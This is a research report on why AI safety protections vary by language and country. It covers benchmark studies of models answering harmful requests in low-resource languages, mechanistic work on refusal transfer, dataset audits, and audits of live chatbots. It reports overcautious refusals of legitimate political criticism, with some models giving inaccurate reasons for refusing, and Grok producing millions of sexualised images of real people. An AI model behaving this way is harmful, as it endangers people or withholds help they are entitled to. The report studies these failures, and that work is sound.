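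Grok's results could still be consistent with scrutiny affecting the company as a whole. A developer that worries less about bad publicity may train its model to answer more freely, and that training may have the strongest effect in English, the language with the most examples. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety, but have not tested any explanation. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so it may not face the most pressure in English.

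The South Asian results don't favour any one explanation. Hindi has more text, commercial value and national attention than Odia, so all three explanations predict that it would do better. Marathi's good results are a little harder to attribute to scrutiny, because it gets much less international attention than Hindi. It shares Hindi's script, which may help a model apply what it has learned in one language to the other.

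Comparisons between types of harm give mixed evidence that scrutiny strengthens safeguards. In the joint test, protection against intellectual property violations was the strongest in most languages. This fits the scrutiny explanation, because copyright owners have the money and the motive to sue. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models gave safe answers least often on child abuse, at 86.5%, even though few failures would do a company more damage. The requests in that category may have been harder. Zhang and colleagues also found that models which refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others, a pattern that was strong on MultiJail and much weaker on XSafety. This suggests that much of the models' safety comes from a shared tendency to refuse, which would make it harder for developers to protect users only from the harms that attract attention.

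MultiJail and XSafety have been available since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and this may also explain some of the results. Researchers could check by writing new requests in Bengali and in Assamese, a related language that neither set includes, and comparing models' responses with their responses to MultiJail's old Bengali questions. If models responded safely only to the old questions, that would suggest developers had trained them on those questions.

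## Why protection learned in English transfers imperfectly

A developer could care equally about all its users and still protect Swahili speakers less well than English speakers. Safety training mostly uses English examples, and only part of its effect carries over to other languages. If this incomplete transfer explains most of the safety gaps, more scrutiny would do little to close them until somebody solved that technical problem.

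### How English examples reach other languages

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text in a stage called pretraining. It converts each request into lists of numbers called activations. Texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar activations, even when they are in different languages.

Later, in safety training, the developer gives the model harmful requests, mostly in English, and adjusts its weights until the activations typical of such requests lead to a refusal. A Spanish request that produces nearly the same activations then leads to a refusal too, even if the training included no Spanish.

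Protection learned in English can fail in other languages for several reasons. The model may not understand a request in a language it has rarely seen. It may understand the request but produce activations too different from the English ones to trigger a refusal. Or the activations for harmful and harmless requests in that language may overlap so much that the model answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones.

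*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represented refusal in nearly the same way in all the languages where they were well protected. But outside English, the models often separated harmful and harmless requests poorly.

Experiments that alter a model give better evidence of cause. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, identified a small set of components that two models used for refusals both in English and in another language. Disabling these components raised the share of harmful answers in the other languages by 6 to 12 percentage points, while disabling random components barely changed it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues conclude that these languages depend strictly on English for their safety. That seems too strong, because disabling every safety component they had found, including those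 specific to one language, raised the share by 26 to 37 points. (That average also includes English.)

Speakers of low-resource languages most need the shared safety components, but their languages have the fewest of them. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that these components overlap heavily among high-resource languages but much less between high-resource and low-resource ones.

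*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested a Qwen model in three languages that safety researchers rarely study. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Artificially strengthening the English refusal signal cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

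Scrutiny is a poor explanation for this pattern, because neither Belarusian nor Tajik attracts much outside testing. Tajik has more native speakers, but Belarusian has more digital resources and is closely related to Russian. Tajik is closely related to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet, which may make it harder for a model to apply what it has learned from Persian text. Translation errors could explain some of the difference, since Ivanova used machine translations and checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian.

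### Giving every language the same safety training

Translating English safety examples would be enough if a shortage of examples were the only problem. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on Llama 2, a small Meta model, using equal amounts of translated training data in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The table gives the share of harmful answers to harmful requests, excluding off-topic answers.

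| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Trained on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. Training then helped the high-resource languages much more, even though every language had the same examples. Reinforcement learning relies on a second model to score answers, and this model picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% of the time, no better than chance, in low-resource ones. Shen and colleagues think the cause is too little text in the low-resource languages during pretraining.

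This is the best evidence that a developer can't close the gap just by paying for safety data. But the examples were machine-translated, and bad translations into languages such as Hausa and Igbo could have spoiled the training.

The evidence that more pretraining text would help is also weak. Shen and colleagues repeated the first kind of training on a version of Llama 2 that had seen more multilingual text. The share of harmful answers fell by 2.4 percentage points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, leaving the gap between them at 13.2 points. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and current models are trained on far more text.

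### Harmful requests in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examined whether harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili connect to the safety representation that models learn in English. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English test set, then wrote a second version of each request that fitted the local culture.

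For each language, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, called r. They then compared it with the English difference:

retained signal = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

The dot stands for a multiplication that measures how far two differences point the same way. A result of 100% means that harmful requests in the other language shift the activations along the English refusal direction as far as English ones do. A result of 0% means no shift along that direction, and a negative result means a shift the opposite way.

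Across the three models in the main results, the retained signal was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%. The figure for Swahili was −7% on Mistral and −1% on Qwen 2.5, so the result depends on how a developer built its model as well as on the language.

The literal and culturally adapted requests differed from harmless requests in very similar ways. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models grasp the harmful idea but don't connect it to refusal. However, both calculations subtract the same set of harmless requests, which makes the results more alike whatever the model understands. In a more convincing example, Mistral complied with a harmful request and answered in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it evidently understood the question.

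Oppong and colleagues say their evidence is correlational and that only experiments that change the activations could confirm the cause. They also note that models break Amharic words into many small fragments, which could distort the activations before safety training has any effect. All the models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), and none had explicit safety training in African languages. The study also lacks a comparison language with less text than English but proper safety training of its own, so it can't show whether English safety training failed to transfer because the languages have little text or because the models weren't safety-trained in them.

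### What the safety datasets contain

Developers often cite multilingual datasets as evidence that their models are safe in many languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined what such datasets contain for Hausa, Swahili and French. The review covered 21 resources, 20 of which were counted as separate datasets. Some cover more than one of the languages, so there were 25 entries: seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French. For each entry, the review compared the paper's description of the dataset with its detailed tables and, where possible, with the publicly downloadable files.

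The coverage shrank in several ways:

- **Missing files:** One dataset's paper described 986 Hausa requests, but the release contained 300. Another project advertised 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that didn't exist.
- **Repeated material:** Four of the Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets with different labels. One of them had 101,014 items because it merged three earlier collections.
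- **Poor translation:** One project set a minimum translation score of 70. Its Hausa policy documents scored 66, but it released them anyway. The Swahili ones scored 93.
- **Unchecked labels:** Only six of the 25 entries reported how often annotators agreed with one another in that language.

Onuoha and colleagues also looked for material originally written in each language, across six types of harm. They found it for four types in French, four in Swahili and two in Hausa. Neither African language had any such material on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no self-harm data, even in translation. People often talk about suicide indirectly, so a translated English test may miss the phrases that a Hausa speaker in crisis would use.

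The amount of text in a language only partly explains which data it lacks. Swahili has original data on misinformation because researchers built a dataset around an election. French has far more text but no original misinformation data, because nobody had built an equivalent dataset.

Only one person rated each entry in the audit, and the search probably missed some datasets. The audit also covers only published data, while large developers have private data that outsiders can't inspect. It is therefore a more reliable guide to what a small company or an independent tester could use than to what OpenAI or Google trains on.

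### What safety training costs in usefulness

Poor transfer can also make a model less helpful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four large open models with versions of the same models that lacked the refusal mechanism. They asked harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then chose the more helpful of each pair of answers. They measured the loss of helpfulness from safety training in each language as the share of comparisons won by the version without the refusal mechanism. Comparing two versions of the same model removes most of the effect of its general weakness in a language.

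For most models, safety training reduced the usefulness of answers more in other languages than in English. Speakers of many languages faced what Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty, meaning that safety training protected them less and still made the answers less useful. Even in Chinese, where safety improved nearly as much as in English, the loss of usefulness was usually greater. Refusals explained only part of this loss. On two of the three question sets, the model with safeguards usually answered, but often with less practical detail.

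Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, checked about 100 comparisons apiece. When neither the speaker nor the model judge called a tie, the two agreed on the winner 88% to 93% of the time.

Qwen3 was the exception, with the largest penalty in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that often fail to activate in other languages, so they neither protect nor hinder users. To check their method, they also trained two small Qwen3 models that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples were English safety data. The penalty was 58% in English and 40% to 44% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. This supports the claim that safety training itself causes a penalty. But the penalty was again largest in English, so the evidence that it is usually larger in other languages still comes from the models with the mechanism removed.

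The results for Chinese help separate the possible causes. In the small model with English safety data, the cost in Chinese was 16 points lower than in English. In the larger Qwen3 model that the developer released, it was only 2 points lower, while Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai were still 10 to 13 points lower. Yoon and colleagues think the developer, a Chinese company, had done much more safety training in Chinese. If so, a developer can make its safeguards work in a language it cares about. However, the two models also differ in size, which may explain some of the change. And because a Chinese company has both customers and regulators at home, the results don't show which of them prompted any extra training.

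### Near-equal ability

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, May 2025) still described a large gap in both ability and safety between a handful of dominant languages and the rest. For the best models, much of the ability gap has since closed. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves 99.2% of its English score in Swahili and Bengali, and 98.5% in Yoruba, on Global-MMLU, a general-knowledge exam available in 42 languages.

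A model that does this well almost certainly understands a plainly worded harmful request in Swahili, so poor comprehension is a weak explanation for any remaining safety gap. It is a more plausible explanation for cheaper models, since Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. Anthropic also ran the exam at the highest effort setting, which many products won't use.

But a model can understand a request and still not refuse it, as Mistral did in Swahili. Better understanding can also make a failure more dangerous. When Shen and colleagues sent GPT-4 harmful requests in low-resource languages, roughly a fifth to a third of the answers were off-topic, which gave some accidental protection. A more capable model gives fewer useless answers, so each failure to refuse is more likely to help someone do harm.

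The exam also provides little evidence about slang, hints or mixed languages. The scores exclude questions that safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered (up to 1.7% of questions for any score), so they can't show whether the classifiers work equally well in each language.

Anthropic reports ability separately for 15 languages, but its combined safety results leave out Swahili, Bengali and Yoruba. Ability is easy to test because there is already an exam for it, but MultiJail, an existing safety test, covers Swahili and Bengali.

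### Natural constraint or earlier choices

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds several causes of weak protection, including uneven amounts of pretraining text across languages, too few judgements of answers by native speakers, and poor transfer of safety representations between languages. A developer can pay for more judgements but has less control over how much text exists in a language.

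The smallest languages have a real shortage of text. The Tajik National Corpus, a large collection of Tajik writing, has about 58 million words, while leading models train on trillions. Developers can't quickly buy the books and websites that a language accumulates over generations. Small language communities also have fewer people who can label abusive material, and repeated exposure to it can harm them. Onuoha and colleagues found that one Hausa project had limited its checks for this reason.

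Scarcity of text is a much less convincing explanation for why researchers neglected larger languages such as German and Japanese, which have plenty of it. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety published between 2020 and 2024, and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages. Even high-resource languages other than English received minimal attention, and researchers rarely studied them on their own. The review also found that papers about English often didn't state which language they covered.

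Models' ability scores in Swahili are further evidence of this. If developers could find or create enough Swahili material to teach a model to pass exams, they could probably also have made a few thousand safety examples. The number of examples may not even be the main expense, since one Hindi project in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues used 40,000 carefully filtered training examples to match the results of 200,000.

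Developers have also fixed some failures after researchers exposed them. Onuoha and colleagues cite tests in which a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili, while 2026 models resisted most single translated requests. Long conversations still led to harmful answers often, at about the same rate as in English. The developers may have fixed what public tests measured, as the scrutiny explanation predicts, or general progress may have helped most with the easier cases. Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining weakness may persist because there is little data, or that developers may have collected little data because nobody had publicly exposed the weakness.

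The technical explanation is also hard to reconcile with the Grok and DeepSeek models that were least safe in English. If protection only weakened as it transferred from English, English should always be the safest language.

Scarce text is therefore a good explanation for the gaps in Tajik and Bashkir, and in small or old models. For Swahili, Bengali and especially Korean, the remaining gaps in the best models probably depend more on what developers chose to fund. Revenue could explain those choices without scrutiny, because making a model better at Swahili also attracts customers, while making it safer in Swahili may earn little extra.

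Missing data also weakens scrutiny, as it did when platforms restricted access to posts. Without an existing dataset of Hausa conversations about self-harm, developers have less material for training and outsiders have less for testing.

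## Audits of live products by language and country

In mid-2024, Google's Gemini refused to answer 98% of a set of questions about elections when researchers typed them into its website. Romano, Stanusch and colleagues found in *(S)elected Moderation* (2024) that the API version had no such safeguard. A laboratory test of the API would have missed one of Gemini's strictest protections. An outside audit uses the product as ordinary people do, so it covers everything the company has added to the model, including system prompts, classifiers, web search and rules that depend on the user's location.

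Auditors can't see which part of a live product produced an answer. If a chatbot does worse in Greek, the model may be weaker in Greek, a filter may not work in it, or the search engine may have found poorer web pages. The company may also change the product during the audit without telling anyone. Auditors usually have to type prompts by hand or build software that reads answers off a web page, so their samples tend to be much smaller than in laboratory tests.

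### Questions about elections

In May 2024, the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur and AI Forensics, a European research group, reported that chatbots would recommend disinformation as a campaign strategy for the coming European Parliament elections. The European Commission also asked Microsoft for information about its Copilot chatbot. Microsoft and Google then added a separate layer that stopped their chatbots from answering election questions. Romano and colleagues tested this safeguard only weeks after it was added.

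To test this layer in Copilot, the researchers wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the European elections and half about the American election. They translated the questions into nine other languages and sent each version twice. Copilot refused 90% of the questions about the European elections in English, 80% in Polish, 74% in Italian and 72% in French. It refused 28% in German and less than 30% in Dutch, Greek, Romanian and Swedish.

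Local law can't explain these differences, because the DSA covers Copilot as part of the Bing search engine, whatever language people use. A shortage of data or revenue doesn't explain them well either, since German has more digital text than Polish and a richer market.

The results also fit poorly with the scrutiny explanation. Dutch journalists had helped to bring about the safeguard, yet it rarely worked in Dutch. An earlier investigation had found errors in about a third of Copilot's answers about the 2023 elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland, yet the safeguard worked little better in German than in Dutch. Microsoft seems to have built it quickly in response to outside pressure and made it work best in English. Dutch speakers even got more protection for the American election than for their own. On 20 matched questions in Dutch, Copilot refused 45% of those about the American election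 and 25% of those about the European one, according to *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025).

Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* describes a June 2024 test in which Copilot refused election questions in English but gave wrong or partly wrong answers in other languages, including German. Refusing every election question is a blunt safeguard because it also blocks people who only want to know how to vote, so German speakers would have been better off than English speakers if Copilot had answered them correctly. ChatGPT almost never refused in any language, and it also gave false information.

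Three months after the first tests, Stanusch and colleagues again asked Copilot 50 questions about the European elections in four languages. The refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and the rates in Dutch and Romanian were now similar to these. The gap between languages had almost disappeared because the best-protected ones had lost most of their protection. Microsoft may have relaxed the safeguard because the elections were over, but it didn't announce the change, and the researchers found it only by chance.

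Pressure aimed at a particular language may work better. The research group AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots' answers about German state elections in 2024, and says its work made Copilot's safeguards in German substantially more reliable. Problems with election information continued elsewhere. MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini often gave unreliable and inconsistent guidance when the Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested them during that year's Hungarian election.

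### Crisis lines for the wrong country

A chatbot can respond kindly to a suicidal user but give them a phone number that doesn't work in their country. In a study published in 2025, researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots by posing as users in a growing crisis. According to Scienceline, 23 of the chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for another country. The researchers rated 15 of the 29 marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate.

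Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the wrong emergency numbers that chatbots gave were American. Even after the researchers said where they were, only just over half of the chatbots gave the right number.

This gap depends on country more than language. An English speaker in India who receives an American number is no better off than a Polish speaker who does. The United States has the most lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, so scrutiny could explain why chatbots give American numbers by default. But American helplines also appear more often in training text, so a model without the user's location will tend to give those.

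Giving users a suitable helpline number for their country isn't technically difficult. When one tester used a VPN to appear to be in different countries, ChatGPT and Gemini both gave suitable numbers for each. Many of the weaker chatbots probably come from small companies that haven't bought or built a directory of helplines. If so, cost and the developer's resources matter more than whether anyone is watching a particular country.

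General safety scores can hide a failure to direct people to usable help. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content but 70.3% on giving resources that the user could act on. Even in English, the language with the most safety training, a test that checks only for harmful content would miss much of what a person in crisis needs.

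### Advertisements that break the rules

Global Witness, a campaign group, tests platforms by submitting advertisements that clearly violate their rules. It withdraws any approved advertisements before the public can see them. Because platforms check advertisements before publishing them, an approval shows that the initial check failed.

In March 2022, Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved all eight. Facebook had hired about 100 reviewers for Myanmar more than three years earlier. In June 2022, Facebook approved all twelve advertisements in a similar test in Ethiopia. Global Witness told Meta about the result and then submitted two more, which Facebook also approved.

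Facebook didn't reliably catch such material in its home market either. In late 2022, it approved 15 of 20 ads containing death threats against American election workers, including nine of the ten in English and six of the ten in Spanish. YouTube and TikTok caught the threats and suspended the accounts behind them. Facebook's failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia may therefore reflect weak checks on ads everywhere as much as neglect of those two countries.

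YouTube's results differ more by country. Before the 2022 American midterm elections, it rejected every advertisement containing election disinformation that Global Witness submitted. In early 2024, Global Witness and the digital rights group Access Now submitted 48 such advertisements in India, in English, Hindi and Telugu, and YouTube approved them all. Language can't explain why it approved the English ones. However, the tests were more than a year apart, and Google objected that later checks can still block an initially approved advertisement.

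### Weaker answers in Persian, Russian and Chinese

ADL compared English and Persian answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok between 9 and 30 March 2026, shortly after American and Israeli strikes started a war with Iran. It asked about the war and about antisemitism, putting each prompt to each chatbot ten times in each language. ADL reports eight prompts and 800 responses, but eight prompts would have produced 640. It probably used ten prompts, since ten would produce 800 responses and the published examples include a "Prompt 10".

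Every chatbot gave better answers in English. When the researchers asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini's English answers called the word antisemitic. Its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and geopolitics, although Persian speakers also understand the word as an insult.

Other differences involved plain facts. ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. Claude gave the number of American deaths in English, but in several Persian answers it described the war as something that might happen, though in at least one it recognised that the war had begun. This may be because the chatbots searched the web less often for Persian speakers, which a test of the model alone wouldn't have revealed.

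ADL, an advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism, did a qualitative analysis. Its researchers used a language model to summarise the responses and then read them themselves, but didn't calculate a failure rate for each language, so the size of the gap is unknown. Gemini translated the Persian answers, including its own, and a native speaker checked a random sample of only 20, plus some of the quoted examples. The prompts also imitated someone who had already come across conspiracy theories, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models answer ordinary questions.

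Some of ADL's findings also depend on the definition of antisemitism, and ADL applied what it calls a Western framework. One of Gemini's Persian answers said that whether Iran spreads antisemitism depends on the definition, and mentioned the one from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance. ADL presents this answer as an example of softer language. Critics who think that definition can treat legitimate criticism of Israel as antisemitism might consider the answer more accurate than the English one. The findings about missing links and outdated information don't depend on the definition.

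An audit that covered more languages found that English was far from the best protected. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. They ran the audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells services to AI developers. They counted a response as a failure if it contained a false claim or didn't answer the question.

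| Language | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| French | 34.3% |
| Italian | 38.7% |
| English | 43.0% |
| German | 43.3% |
| Spanish | 48.0% |
| Chinese | 51.3% |
| Russian | 55.0% |

French and Italian speakers got better answers than English speakers, although English has more text, more revenue and more scrutiny. Chinese and Russian came last despite having plenty of text. Sadeghi and colleagues blame poor sources and state-controlled narratives in those two languages. Refusals could also explain some of the difference, because a chatbot counts as failing whether it repeats a sensitive claim or declines to discuss it.

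A July 2026 follow-up, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, all favouring China. In response to typical users' questions, the chatbots repeated false information 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

The subject of a question affected the error rate more than its language did. Across both languages, the chatbots gave false information 35% of the time about Taiwan and 20% of the time about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media supply many of the sources. In English, for example, Mistral's chatbot correctly rejected a story about millions of Taiwanese people petitioning to impeach their president, but in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

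Results for individual chatbots are less reliable. Meta AI had the largest relative gap, but it was tested on only 20 answers in each language, of which two were false in English (10%) and five in Mandarin (25%). ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin.

### State media in the training data

Chatbots can pick up a government's views without searching the web, because their training text also includes state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process in six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026).

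Researchers first examined CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

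Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers gave several commercial models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the wider Chinese web. The models had probably seen the state media phrases in training.

The researchers then trained a small Llama 2 model on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. This experiment is the paper's best evidence of cause, because the researchers changed only the training text. It can't show how large the effect is in commercial models, whose developers use far more data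 and much more elaborate training.

Commercial models showed the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, without knowing which language had been used for each. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time, as they would by chance.

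The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

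These findings complicate the scarce-data explanation. A developer could collect ten times as much Chinese text and its model could still reproduce the government's views, because the problem is who wrote the text and who was prevented from writing. Persian may have a similar problem, since the Iranian state controls much of the country's media, but Waight and colleagues didn't include Iran.

Scrutiny may also contribute to the pattern. Journalists who can't criticise their government are usually less able to investigate how a chatbot describes it, so press freedom affects both the training text and the chance that someone notices a problem. The Llama experiment shows that training text alone can produce a slant, but not why developers haven't corrected it.

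### Criticism of governments that punish critics

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies to see whether governments that restrict speech also make chatbots less willing to criticise them. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust.

The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In March 2026 they asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in each place. They sent every request in English through the API from Australia, with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off. These choices made the study closer to a laboratory test than to an audit of a live product, but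 they also ruled out the user's language and location as causes of any differences between places.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones, but the rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
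| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 produced a flyer every time the researchers asked for one criticising Donald Trump or King Charles. It refused every time the target was Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the crown prince of Saudi Arabia, sometimes claiming that it didn't criticise any political leader. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused.

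Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The Board's table also gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan, although the Board writes that the model refused nothing. If some of the table's labels are in the wrong order, the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3 and the figures match the text.

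The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the test covered only ten places. The researchers estimated that the odds of refusal were about nine times higher for restrictive places, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 27, after allowing for differences between models. They found no significant difference in how often models refused to give opinions about governments or to write material referring to violence.

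Several details in these results suggest a cause other than repressive governments pushing developers to restrict criticism, though that remains possible. Pressure on Google should affect both of its models, yet Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Gemini 3 Pro also refused every request for a flyer about the king of Cambodia and wrote every flyer about Turkey's president, as did Llama 4 Maverick. Turkey is a much larger market than Cambodia, so its government should have more leverage over American companies. Gemini's reasoning often mentioned laws against insulting the monarchy, which it could have learned about from ordinary text.

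Concern for users' safety is another possible cause. When models advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in 57% of cases involving restrictive governments and 12% of those involving permissive ones. A warning about Thai law may help protect someone in Bangkok, but a refusal withholds help they may want despite the risk.

The Board is more worried about people in free countries, such as demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against China or Saudi Arabia. Its flyer test doesn't quite cover that case, because each request set the protest in the country being criticized, and a model could reasonably have assumed that the user or other protesters were there. The limericks avoid this problem, and models generally refused them less often than flyers, so the overall figures may overstate how often models would refuse to help people in Brisbane.

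State influence is most plausible for DeepSeek, which operates under Chinese law. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about China's authorities were favourable. But some of the American models also refused to criticise China's leader, although they have no comparable legal duty to the Chinese government.

Neither study establishes a motive. The Oversight Board says it can't determine why the models behaved as they did, and Waight and colleagues think the influence they found was indirect and unintentional. If a government fills the web with its own articles and punishes people who write anything else, that censorship may restrict models through their training data, even if the government never contacts an AI company.

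In Vietnam, by contrast, leaked documents linked Facebook's restrictions to a decision by its chief executive. Similar evidence about chatbots would have to come from developers' instructions or records of government requests, which the Board wants AI companies to publish. Several companies did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked them about the Board's findings (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*).

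## What changed when pressure rose in some places

Facebook's hiring for Myanmar in 2018 followed sudden scrutiny, and such responses are some of the best evidence of a company's motives. But before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Pressure usually peaks when a problem is at its worst, and some problems then fade on their own. The company may have already planned the change, or changed something else in the same week. A comparison is much more convincing if it includes a similar group that never came under pressure, but most cases have no such group.

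### Grok in January 2026

Grok could undress people in photos for months before this caused an outcry. *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, reports that Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat noticed the capability in May 2025. That August, xAI, which owns X, added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's own website.

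Requests on X grew through December and jumped on the 31st, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's public account over the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children and estimated 65%. It also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. That figure is based on 101 images found in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction.

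| Date (2026) | Outside pressure | Change to Grok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 January | France opens an investigation | None announced |
| 8–9 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok | X limits the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | None announced |
| 12 January | The UK regulator Ofcom opens an investigation | None announced |
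| 14 January | California announces an investigation | X announces a worldwide limit on editing photos of real people, and geoblocking of generated images where they are illegal |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok, and California orders xAI to stop | None announced |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation | None announced |

The subscriber limit was an unusual safeguard because it could earn the company money. X argued that it could hold paying users accountable. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert quoted in Nolan (2026), *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, replied that people can give false details and that catching an offender afterwards does not change the model. The British government said X had turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026),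 verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%, but Grok would have been no more likely to refuse any particular request.

The share of Grok images collected by AI Forensics that showed people in minimal clothing also fell, from about half in the last week of December to below 10% by 13–14 January. Before X's announcement, NPR's reporters found that Grok's account had stopped producing images of scantily clad women, though it still made some of men.

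Most of the improvement on X therefore came before the announcement of 14 January, so California's investigation, which began the same day, can't have caused it. The French investigation, the Commission's order, the Asian blocks and two weeks of bad press all came early enough to have contributed, but their timing doesn't show how much each one did. The subscriber limit also changed who was making requests, and the craze may have been fading. Still, a fall from half to under a tenth in about two weeks is hard to explain without a deliberate change by the company.

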